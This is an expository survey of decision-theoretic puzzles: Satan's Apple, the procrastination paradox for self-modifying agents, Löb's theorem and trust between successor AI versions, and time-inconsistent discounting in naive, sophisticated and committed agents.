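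It would help if the risk of a lapse shrank quickly enough from one piece to the next, whereas making each lapse a thousand times less likely would only spread the lapses out. If the chance of a lapse at piece n is 1/n², for example, the expected number of lapses is less than two, and Eve is certain to take only finitely many pieces.

An occasional lapse would save the owner of the wine, who needs to open the bottle only once.

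### Treating a choice as evidence

The argument for taking every piece relies on causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory judges an act by how good an outcome the agent should expect if she learned that she had done it. If adviser 37 thinks the other advisers reason in much the same way, a decision to refuse is evidence that they will refuse too. An evidential decision theorist counts that as a reason to refuse, even though the decision doesn't affect the others.

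The evidence needn't be strong. The first piece is worth 1/2 and expulsion is a loss of 10, so if we ignore any difference in which other pieces she eats, Eve should refuse the first piece if doing so lowers her probability of expulsion by more than 5 percentage points. For the tenth piece, a reduction of about 0.01 percentage points is enough.

But this reply depends on what Eve believes about herself. If each choice gives her no evidence about the others, as Meacham assumes, then she should also take every piece under evidential decision theory. In *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, Bales considers this assumption contrived, because taking one piece would normally be strong evidence that Eve will take others.

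Evidential decision theorists also have to accept the theory's advice in Newcomb's problem. One box always contains $1,000. A nearly perfect predictor has put a million dollars in a second, closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, although taking the $1,000 as well can't change what is in it.

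### Sticking to a plan

The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if it doesn't change the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses this idea, often called resolute choice. On this view, if Eve sensibly planned to stop after a million pieces, she should refuse the next one because of her plan, although she would get more apple by taking it.

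Defenders of resolute choice must give up the idea that a rational agent always does what best serves her aims at the time. The encyclopedia uses Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle to show why this is hard to accept. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You will get the money before it is time to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't drink. Gauthier and McClennen think you should carry out the plan if you did well to form it. Many people find it absurd to make yourself ill when you have nothing left to gain.

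Resolute choice also doesn't help Eve if she never made a plan. White (2017) judges choices by the plans the agent could reasonably have adopted, whether or not the agent adopted them. White's example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,001 settings. Each week he can earn $10,000 by permanently raising the electric current by an amount too small to feel, but the highest settings are agonising. By this standard, Eve would be wrong to take the whole apple, since no reasonable plan includes that. It is less clear when she should stop, because a plan to take one more piece is always at least as reasonable.

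Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think the self-torturer doesn't need a plan. In their view, he may sometimes choose less than the best option at that moment, and rationality requires him to do so often enough to avoid agony. He needs to do so only once if he then stops for good. Eve has to refuse all but finitely many pieces, unless her first refusal ends the offers.

### Is the inability to bind a good excuse?

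Meacham objects to blaming Eve's ruin on her inability to bind herself. If she could bind herself, she would have extra options and so face a different problem. Standard decision theory may do well in that problem, but this doesn't excuse its advice in the original one. An omniscient agent might also avoid many bad results, but we still expect a theory to give good advice to agents who aren't omniscient.

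Meacham would accept the excuse if no decision rule could save an agent that can't bind itself, but he describes one that can. His "cohesive decision theory" ranks complete strategies, which cover every decision the agent might face, by the agent's initial beliefs and utilities. The agent then does what the best strategy prescribes for its current situation. It doesn't need willpower or an earlier plan, because following the rule means acting as it would have wanted to bind itself to act.

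The rule allows Eve to stop but doesn't require her to. No strategy is best in Satan's Apple, and in such cases Meacham permits any choice within a tiny distance of the supremum, which is 1 here. If that distance is 0.001, stopping after 10 or any larger number of pieces is close enough. So from the eleventh piece onwards, Eve may either take each piece or refuse it. If she always takes it, she loses the Garden. Meacham notes that resolute choice gives a stronger result, because it can require her to stop if she planned to.

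Cohesive decision theory also has drawbacks. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if he goes there. The best complete strategy is to go and not drink, so under this theory he should go, even though he will probably drink.

### Judging the whole series

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that each of Eve's choices was rational but the series as a whole was not. People make individual decisions at particular times, so if every decision was rational, they see nothing left to criticise. They also think that a separate verdict on the series couldn't motivate anyone. Nor could Eve use such a verdict to work out which choice to change, because God would still have expelled her if she had refused any one piece and taken all the others.

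Arntzenius and colleagues apply the same view to Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent, and he happens to say "0" every time. They would criticise him only if he could have formed an intention at the start to keep saying "1" but didn't. If he couldn't, they think he did nothing irrational, even though he could have won the prize by saying "1" every time.

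Others want plans and choices to fit together more closely. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, considers the principle that if it is rational to choose a plan, it should be rational to carry it out. Some versions of causal decision theory violate this principle even when there are only finitely many choices.

Judging choices one at a time can also require the impossible. Bacon (2011), in *A paradox for supertask decision makers*, describes infinite series in which an agent can respond rationally to any single choice but not to all of them. For example, suppose every choice in a series comes after an earlier one, so there is no first choice. At each step, the agent earns a reward for pressing a button if it has never pressed before, and for not pressing if it has. It can always earn the current reward by checking what it did earlier, but it can't earn them all. If it ever earns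 a reward by pressing, it has never pressed before, so it missed the reward at every earlier step. If it never presses, it misses every reward.

### Eve and the money pump

Philosophers often argue that preferences are irrational if they lead an agent through a series of attractive trades to a certain loss. Such a series is called a money pump. Suppose Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. He starts with C and pays to swap it for B, then B for A, and then A for C. He ends up with the computer he started with and three dollars less.

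Eve's preferences aren't circular, but a series of improvements still leaves her worse off than when she started. Bartha and colleagues examine several ways out, including binding, and conclude that if none of these works, money pump arguments are invalid. Anyone who accepts this must find another reason to call Alex's preferences irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion about Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. They think a Dutch book that needs infinitely many bets proves nothing about an agent's rationality, but leave open whether a finite one proves anything. The same distinction would preserve the case against Alex, who loses money after only three trades.

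Bartha and colleagues explore one way out, in which Eve keeps revising her predictions of her own behaviour as she deliberates. They use a simpler version of the puzzle, in which her first refusal ends the offers and God expels her only if she takes every piece. If she thinks she has a 1 per cent chance of refusing each piece, she is certain to refuse one eventually, so she can safely take the current piece, which makes her more confident that she will. But if she thinks her chance of refusing piece n is only 1/n², then after taking piece 9 she would have a 90 per cent chance of taking all the rest. She should therefore refuse piece 9, which makes her less confident that she will take it.

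Bartha and colleagues prove that her predictions can stop changing only when she is certain, for each piece, whether she would take it if she got that far. If she is certain that she will refuse piece 1,000,001, she can safely take the first million. But it would also be safe to refuse a later piece instead, so she could do better by taking piece 1,000,001 too. The only reason her prediction doesn't change is that their method of revision never changes a prediction that is already certain.

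Bales defends causal decision theory by questioning whether a bad result in Satan's Apple counts against it. Whatever series of choices Eve makes, another would have been better, so if a theory is at fault whenever it foreseeably leads to a worse result than some available alternative, every theory is at fault here. But Bales has to accept that causal decision theory may not apply to every infinite problem. The defence also ignores the size of the loss. If Eve stops after a million pieces, she misses only a little more apple, but if she takes the whole apple, she loses the Garden.

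## A button that a later version of the agent can always press

Eve loses the Garden because she makes each choice in isolation from the later ones. An agent can also fail by relying too heavily on its later choices, even when a best option exists. Suppose pressing a button is worth 1 to an agent, whatever day it does so, and never pressing it is worth 0. Unlike the button whose payoff keeps growing, this one gives the agent no reason to wait, because pressing it today is as good as any other option.

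The problem goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's note "The Procrastination Paradox", which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute included in its 2013 list of workshop papers, *7 new technical reports and a new paper*. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that can either press a button or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will still be pressed later. Either way the button will be pressed, so it concludes that it can wait. Every later version of the agent reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button.

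An agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting would also never press this button, but it needn't believe anything false. The procrastinating agent wrongly believes that a later version of itself will press it. The agents that Schiavone and colleagues study put off work because work carries a penalty, but pressing this button carries none, so a penalty can't explain the delay.

### How trust permits waiting

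Fallenstein and Soares are interested in agents that can rewrite their own code. AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility. But an agent that might turn itself into something quite different has to treat its future versions as part of its environment and predict what they will do.

It can't do this by predicting each of their actions. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives the reason, which it calls the Vingean principle. An agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent therefore has to reason in more general terms. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its chess moves, or they would have been world-class players themselves, but they knew it would try to win.

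In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted program, the suggester, can propose a different action if it also supplies a formal proof that the action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. If all the theorems of the theory used in the proofs are true, the agent never does worse than its default.

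Now suppose the suggester proposes an action that turns the agent into a successor of the same design, with its own default and its own suggester. The agent can approve this if it can prove three things:

1. The action is worth whatever the successor's behaviour will be worth.
2. The successor's default is at least as good as the agent's own default.
3. Whatever the successor does is at least as good as the successor's default.

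The first two claims are facts about the environment, but the third depends on the successor's reasoning. The successor departs from its default only when it has a proof that the other action is at least as good, so the third claim follows if everything the successor proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares therefore add to the agent's theory the assumption that if the successor's theory proves a statement, that statement is true.

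The agent's default action is to press the button, which is worth 1. Waiting is worth whatever the successor's action is worth. The successor will either press, which is worth 1, or wait because it has a proof that waiting is worth at least 1. By the trust assumption, such a proof is correct. Waiting is therefore worth at least 1 in either case, and this argument is the proof the agent needs in order to wait. If the suggester offers this proof at every step, the agent never presses.

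If every version waits, the value of waiting now depends only on the value of waiting next time. The two values must be equal, which is true if both are 1 and also if both are 0. The true value is 0, but the trust assumption lets the agent prove that it is at least 1.

### Löb's theorem

An agent whose theory is consistent and includes basic arithmetic cannot make the trust assumption about a successor that uses the same theory, even though the agent already relies on that theory. Applied to the false statement 0 = 1, the assumption becomes "if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". This amounts to saying that the theory never proves 0 = 1, which means that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

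According to Löb's theorem, published in 1955, a theory that proves "if C is provable, then C is true" for some claim C must already prove C. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then C is true."

1. Suppose S has a proof. The theory can check that proof, so it also proves that S is provable. Together with S itself, this gives a proof of C.
2. The theory can carry out the first step, so it proves "if S is provable, then C is provable".
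3. By assumption, the theory proves "if C is provable, then C is true". Combining the two gives "if S is provable, then C is true", which is S. So S has a proof.
4. By the first step, C has a proof too.

C can be any claim, including "someone will press the button". A theory that trusts all its own proofs therefore proves everything. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a theory would prove every possible action to be at least as good as the successor's default.

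The difficulty also arises in many logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the argument needs only self-referential sentences and three rules, which many of these logics contain. Under these rules, an agent knows what follows from the things it knows, knows that it knows those things, and knows whatever the logic proves. With the other usual assumptions about knowledge or belief, the rules lead to a contradiction. The paper concludes that most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two logics that avoid the problem.

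### Harmless changes that an agent can't approve

Without the trust assumption, an agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't show that its successor's proofs are correct. It therefore can't show that waiting is as good as pressing, so it takes the default and presses the button.

The same gap prevents the agent from approving changes that are obviously safe. If the suggester proposes a faster way of storing memories and changes nothing else, the agent still has to prove that the new version will act only on correct proofs. It can't do this, even though the new version would use the same axioms and check proofs the same way. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. Fallenstein and Soares describe this obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that removing it may bring the paradox back.

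*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains why approving a successor is harder than approving a single act. A single act requires only one judgement to be right, but to hand over to a successor, the agent has to affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. One way to avoid this is to let the successor prove theorems but not act on them. In a machine that rewrites itself, that could mean putting some parts of the code off limits. The successor is then easier to trust because it is allowed to do less.

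The obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that this is better than its default of staying the same. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the machine has a second problem because it can't prove that its own theory is consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could approve any action, so it might happen to approve the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than staying the same.

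### Chains of theories

One partial solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅. This avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem because no theory has to prove that its own theorems are true, but the agent can rewrite itself only seven times this way. If each delay also uses up one level, the agent can put off pressing the button at most seven times. At T₀ it has no weaker successor to trust, so it presses. Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory because successors are supposed to become more capable, yet each one here can prove less than the one before.

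Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an endless chain of theories, each proving that whatever the next one proves is true. Fallenstein (2013) notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but not sound, meaning that they never contradict themselves but do prove some falsehoods. For example, each agent in an endless line could prove that someone will press the button, although nobody ever does. No contradiction would appear, because at every step the press could still lie ahead.

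Fallenstein's note, which reports joint work with Paul Christiano, constructs an endless chain of sound theories by requiring less trust between them. Each theory Tₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic and one extra axiom: if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. For any particular n, a program can check whether it encodes such a proof. If ZFC is consistent, no number does, so every theory proves that the next one is consistent. But ordinary arithmetic can't prove this for all n at once. If it could, the first theory would be inconsistent, by an argument like Löb's.

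An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust that theory's proofs of some claims. One such claim is "the AI never destroys the world", if a computation can check whether the world still exists at any given step. If the claim were false, it would fail at a particular step, and the successor's theory could prove the failure using that computation. If the theory also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent and proves that the world will always survive, the world will. An agent with this goal can approve an endless series of rewrites.

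The same reasoning doesn't cover "someone eventually presses the button", because this can't be shown to be false at any single step. The goals for AIXI-like agents differed in a similar way: there was always a best policy for avoiding something forever, but not always one for eventually achieving something.

Requiring more trust limits which chains are possible. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, consider 2-consistency, which is stronger than consistency and also rules out some false theorems. No program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong theories that are all 2-consistent and each prove that the next one is 2-consistent. Łełyk and Walsh ask whether such sequences exist if a program doesn't have to be able to list them. The answer depends partly on how the sequence is written in the language of arithmetic.

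### What discounting adds

Fallenstein and Soares extend the sound chain to a wider range of goals by discounting. Suppose the agent earns a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and the weights of all the steps have a finite sum. Then an action is at least as good as the default if no finite calculation proves otherwise. At each step, the calculation adds what the action has earned so far to the most it could still earn, and checks that the total is no lower than anything the default has earned by any step. This makes the comparison a claim about every step, like the one about the world's survival. The method requires the utilities, the weights and the sum of the weights to be fractions that a program can calculate.

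With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, pressing the button at once is worth 1. After 22 steps of waiting, the remaining steps can add at most 0.98 in total. A finite calculation is therefore enough to show that waiting forever is worse than pressing now.

However, an agent that discounts does care when it presses, so the designers have removed the paradox partly by changing the goal. They also have to choose the right default. The proofs show only that the agent does at least as well as its default, so if the default is to do nothing, an agent that never presses the button meets the standard.

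Discounting also doesn't suit every goal. It makes the utility function continuous, so the function can't represent the view that extinction would be a great loss no matter how late it came.

### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that assigns probabilities to statements doesn't need to be certain that its successor is right. In 2013, Christiano and colleagues proposed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities. Fallenstein and Soares report that an agent using this logic puts off pressing the button in almost the same way as one that uses proofs.

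A later approach uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can consult it (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015, *Reflective Oracles*). A program could try the familiar trick of asking what it will output and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering some questions at random. If it answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 or 0 with equal probability, and neither answer is systematically wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues use such oracles to describe agents that treat other agents as an ordinary part of their environment.

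Suppose each agent in an endless line asks the oracle whether a later agent is certain to press the button. The agent presses if the answer is no, and may press or wait if the answer is yes. The oracle can't assign a probability below 1 to a press on day 5 or later. If it did, the probability of a press on day 6 or later would also be below 1, so the agent on day 5 would press, making a press on day 5 or later certain. The same reasoning applies to every other day, so the oracle must always answer yes, which leaves every agent free to wait. If they all wait, a program that looks for the first press runs forever. The oracle can give any answer about the result of such a program, so its answers remain consistent even though nobody presses.

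According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a program can approximate some reflective oracles with guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, but others can't be approximated even this way. It is hard to justify assuming that all the players in a game share one oracle, according to the paper. That assumption is easier to accept for successive versions of a single agent, but sharing an oracle also allows them all to expect a button press that never happens.

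### Recursion without a base case

Some people think the paradox is just a faulty recursion. A recursive definition needs a base case, such as the zero that ends a countdown. The agent shows that the button will be pressed if the next version is right to expect it, but nothing establishes that any version is right. If each version could hand over only to one with a smaller whole number, the numbers would run out and one version would press.

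This diagnosis is correct, and the chain from T₇ down to T₀ is a countdown of this kind. But designers still need a way to let an agent trust its successors without limiting how many there can be. The error is easier to see from outside the formal system than from within it, because each agent reasons correctly from the assumption that its successor's proofs are true. That assumption seems reasonable until one applies it to an endless line of agents.

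The problem may also not matter in a finite world. If the button has a known last day, an agent that has waited until then must press it, since it has no successor to rely on. If the button might disappear at any time, waiting is worse than pressing now, and a sound theory won't prove otherwise, so the agent presses. The Löbian obstacle is also less serious if the agent will rewrite itself only a limited number of times. An agent that starts with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ can rewrite itself a million times, though its designers would have to accept a million layers of added assumptions.

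The endless case can still serve as a test. A person can see immediately that someone has to press the button at some point, so a formal system that misses this fails to capture easy reasoning, and relying on it for harder judgements about successors would be risky. The underlying mathematics also applies when computing power is limited, since a version of Löb's theorem holds for reasoners that can write proofs only up to a certain length.

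*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) questions the use of proofs, because an agent's proofs about its environment start from assumed probabilities and so are no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but think it is a natural one for reasoning about a successor's code. A comment on the forum post *seeking collaborators* suggests avoiding part of the problem by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while the AI it produces grows more powerful. Such an AI might still become very capable, and it could be easier to argue that it will have the properties its designers want.

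### Trusting and testing successors

More recent work on trust has moved from proofs to expected utility. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version, given the chance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

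In one form of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start. Demski and colleagues prove that if this agent's payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself, because an unmodified agent could have behaved in the same way. This agent would also press the button, because a policy of never pressing is worth 0. But it makes all its decisions in one calculation, so no version of it has to trust another. That calculation also requires the foresight that the Vingean principle rules out.

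The other form chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose such an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red. To prove that this form of agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that it faces no such coordination problems. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for a more realistic one about how well the agent foresees its later choices.

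*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to *Understanding Trust*, allows this foresight to be imperfect. If the agent's error in foreseeing a later choice reduces value by at most some small amount, then modifying itself can look better by at most that amount. Full trust requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the later choices that the agent could modify.

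Trust in this sense doesn't guarantee that anyone presses the button. An agent that chooses one action at a time and expects a later version of itself to press the button is indifferent between pressing and waiting. It has no reason to modify itself, and it may wait forever.

Developers of self-improving AI systems usually rely on tests instead of proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that an automatic gate that must accept or reject each proposed update can't accept all the real improvements and nothing else. Their proof constructs an update that runs the gate on its own code, then works badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The result also holds for randomized gates, even if they may be wrong a third of the time. The agent that uses ZFC errs on the side of rejecting, and as long as its theory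 is sound, every update it accepts is at least as good as its default.

Moser and colleagues show that a gate can be exactly right about a more limited question, such as how well an update performs within a fixed number of steps. But they also construct a series of updates in which each one raises the score on that question and lowers the true score. A test of fixed length also can't distinguish an agent that will press the button after the test ends from one that never will.

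Test scores can also mislead developers about an agent's successors. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code, producing a family tree of modified versions. Earlier systems expanded the branches that scored best on programming tests, on the assumption that agents that program well would produce better successors. Wang and colleagues find that an agent's score often doesn't match its potential for further improvement.

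## An agent that keeps changing its mind about the best time

The agents in the procrastination paradox all have the same goal, and they go wrong by trusting one another. An agent can also put off an action forever because its judgement of the best time changes as the days pass. Suppose pressing a button on day t earns a reward of t, and an agent counts only rewards from today and the next 10 days. On day 1, its best plan is to press on day 11. On day 2, day 12 also counts, so it plans to press then instead. On day 11, it plans to press on day 21, and it keeps postponing, so it gets nothing.

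Each day, this agent has an easy choice among 11 possible pressing days, the last of which is best. Each day's utility function is also continuous, because nothing more than 10 days ahead affects it. The agent can therefore have a best plan at every moment and still never act. If it instead counted everything up to day 100, regardless of the current date, it would press on day 100.

Lattimore and Hutter give a version in which the agent looks only one step ahead and the payoffs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The next payoff is always better than the current one, so the agent keeps waiting and earns nothing. Many game-playing programs also search a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely does serious harm because most strategy games don't keep rewarding delay in this way.

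### How a preference reverses

The agent's judgement can also change without a sharp cutoff. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is n days away has a weight of 1/(1 + n). Suppose an agent can have 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 12:

| Day of judgement | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Day 5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Day 9 | 25 | 25 |
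| Day 10 | 50 | 33.3 |

The agent plans to wait for the 100 but takes the 50 when day 10 comes, although it has learned nothing new. It changes its mind because the two extra days of waiting cut a reward's weight by only about 15 per cent when viewed from day 0, but by two-thirds when viewed from day 10. With exponential discounting at a factor of 0.9 per day, the 100 would be worth 1.62 times as much as the 50 on every day up to day 10, so the agent would never reverse its preference.

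Lattimore and Hutter prove that a way of discounting is time consistent in every environment if and only if, on each day k, the agent's weights for day k onwards equal its day 1 weights for those dates, all multiplied by one positive number. Multiplying all the weights by one number doesn't change which plan is best. But if the ratio between two dates' weights changes, some pair of rewards will produce a reversal. In the example, day 10 has 1.18 times the weight of day 12 when seen from day 0, and 3 times when seen from day 10. The preference reverses whenever the later reward is between 1.18 and 3 times the earlier one, and here it is twice as large.

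The economist Robert Strotz had already found an important special case in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He distinguishes weights that depend on how far away a date is from weights that depend on the date itself. Someone may look forward to champagne on September 26 because the day is close or because it is their birthday. A birthday keeps its importance as it approaches, so it causes no reversal. If weights depend only on distance, exponential discounting is the only consistent kind.

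Small inconsistencies do little harm over a short period. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, measured by the agent's first set of weights, is limited by how much the weights change from step to step, so rounding errors in an exponential discount factor can't cause a disaster. But small changes can add up over many steps, and the moving-horizon agent's changes are large, because each morning it gives full weight to a day that had no weight the night before.

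These definitions compare best plans, so they don't apply when no plan is best. Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2017) note in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* that it is then unclear how to define time consistency. An agent facing the endless button that pays 1 − 1/t is still consistent in the sense that it never reverses its ranking of two dates.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

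Strotz asked what people do when they can reconsider their plans at any time. Economists now distinguish three types:

- A naive agent follows whichever plan looks best today and wrongly expects to keep to it.
- A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and chooses the best action today in light of that.
- A committed agent chooses a plan once and binds itself to it.

If an agent's preferences are time consistent and a best plan exists, all three types do equally well. Otherwise they can act at very different times:

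| Problem | Naive | Sophisticated | Committed from day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button that pays t, with a 10-day moving horizon | Never | Some day from 1 to 11 | Day 11 |
| Task that costs 25 and then brings 10 a day | Never | Day 1, 2 or 3 | Day 2 |
| Prize of 4, 6, 9 or 14 on days 1 to 4 | Day 3 | Day 1 | Day 4 |

In the last two problems, the agent counts anything after today at half its value, however far away it is. Economists call this present bias. Putting the task off until tomorrow saves the agent 12.5 (half of the 25) and loses it 5 (half of a day's benefit). A delay of two days is still worthwhile, but a delay of three days is not. The naive agent expects to do the task tomorrow, so it waits, and it makes the same choice every day. Strotz calls this the "mañana effect". The sophisticated agent does the task as soon as it foresees that waiting would mean a delay of three days.

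With the prize, foresight makes the outcome worse. On day 1, the naive agent waits because half of 14 is more than 4. It waits again on day 2, but on day 3 it prefers 9 now to half of 14. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the 9 on day 3. On day 2 that 9 is worth only 4.5, so it would take the 6 instead. On day 1 the 6 is worth only 3, so it takes the 4 immediately. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) finds more generally that naive people act too late when the cost is immediate and too early when the reward is immediate, and that sophistication reduces the first problem but worsens the second.

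A little naivety can cause endless delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, study people who know that they are biased but underestimate how much. Suppose the agent with the task counts later days at 0.5 of their value and will continue to do so, but expects to use 0.6 in future. It then expects its later selves to tolerate a delay of only one day. It concludes that if it waits, it will do the task within two days, which is soon enough for it today. It reasons this way every day and never does the task. If it had expected to use 0.55, it would have correctly predicted a tolerance of two days and done the task by day 3.

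O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that adding a better option can stop someone from acting at all. Suppose the same agent, now fully naive, could do a quick job that costs 5 and brings 10 a day. Waiting a day would save 2.5 and lose 5, so it does the job today. Now add a thorough job that costs 25 and brings 20 a day. If the benefits last long enough, the agent prefers the thorough job, but putting it off for a day saves 12.5 and loses only 10. Every day it plans to do the thorough job tomorrow, so it never does either one. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that people may put off investing for retirement because they keep meaning to find the best investment.

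*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulation with a similar delay. At each of 200 steps, an agent could take a reward of 4 or work towards a reward of 1,000 that took six steps to reach. With one hyperbolic discount function, it planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then start work. It ended with 792 instead of the 33,000 it could have earned. The simulation illustrates the pattern but doesn't establish how impatient an agent must be to delay like this, because the paper's formula and setting actually favour starting at once, by about 100 to 89. Another agent, whose weights were attached to dates, took the small reward for about 100 steps and then gradually switched to the large one. It became more patient but never departed from its plan.

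A naive agent may also wait forever when its preferences never change. Huang and colleagues define the naive agent as one that continues if no stopping time is best, because some plan that involves waiting is better than stopping now. It therefore never presses the endless button.

### Whose judgement should a commitment serve?

People often give something up to commit themselves in advance. Strotz chose to receive his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, which lost him some interest. He thinks people would do this more often if they were certain about their future tastes and opportunities. A commitment that keeps someone from giving in to temptation also keeps them from responding sensibly to unexpected news.

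It isn't obvious that the earlier judgement should override the later one. Strotz compares a person over time to an endless series of individuals with conflicting wishes. As a practical compromise, he would trust people to divide their resources among future dates but would be warier of choices that bring immediate pleasure and later harm. This compromise works well for someone who wants to start saving next year. It helps less with the moving-horizon agent, because its day-1 plan to press on day 11 is no more impartial than its day-2 plan to press on day 12. The reason to bind the agent to either plan is that both lead to a better outcome than never pressing.

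Regret may not help the agent choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Bratman's view that planners should generally avoid changing a plan in ways they will later regret. A person who never saves for retirement will probably regret it. But on day 100, the moving-horizon agent can still press a button worth 100, so it has little reason to regret passing up a reward of 11.

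### A game between successive selves

Lattimore and Hutter treat a sophisticated agent as a series of players, one for each step, as Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari did in 1973. Each player chooses one action and judges the whole outcome by its own weights. A plan is an equilibrium if, in any situation that might arise, no player would gain by changing its own action while the others follow the plan.

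In one example, the first player can end the game at once for a utility of 8. If it continues, the second player chooses between two outcomes, which are worth 9 and 5 by the first player's weights. The second player has different weights and prefers the outcome that the first values at 5. A naive agent continues and gets 5, a committed agent continues and gets 9, and a sophisticated agent stops and gets 8.

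Lattimore and Hutter prove that an equilibrium exists if the rewards still to come shrink toward zero over time. They end the game at later and later dates and solve each shortened game by backward induction. Some sequence of these solutions converges to a plan for the endless game. Because very late rewards hardly matter, no player can gain by departing from that plan.

When late rewards do matter, there may be no equilibrium. The undiscounted button that pays 1 − 1/t has none, because a single change can improve any plan for it. Conflicting preferences aren't the cause, since the players all agree about which outcomes are better.

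With the 10-day moving horizon, there are too many equilibria instead. If the agent plans to press on day 11, it must also plan to press on days 22, 33 and so on, in case it reaches them. On day 11, the press planned for day 22 is too far away to count, so the agent presses. On day 12, it can count that press, so it waits. The first press can be on any day from 1 to 11, with later presses planned every 11 days. Giving the game a last day doesn't solve the problem, because the first press then depends on which day is last. If the last day is day 1,001, the agent presses on day 11, but if it is day 1,002, the agent presses on day 1.

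The first player could choose its favourite equilibrium, in which the agent presses on day 11. But on day 2, the agent would prefer the equilibrium in which it presses on day 12. If it chooses its favourite again each day, it never presses. O'Donoghue and Rabin exclude this by requiring the agent's prediction for any given day to stay the same from one day to the next. Lattimore and Hutter consider the choice between equilibria a further reason to use time-consistent discounting.

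Research on problems in continuous time offers some ways to choose:

- *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) starts from the agent's initial behaviour and repeatedly works out the best response to what its later selves would do. This leads each agent to one equilibrium, which depends on where it started.
- Huang and Zhou (2017), in *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time*, show that under certain conditions one equilibrium is at least as good as all the others from every starting state.

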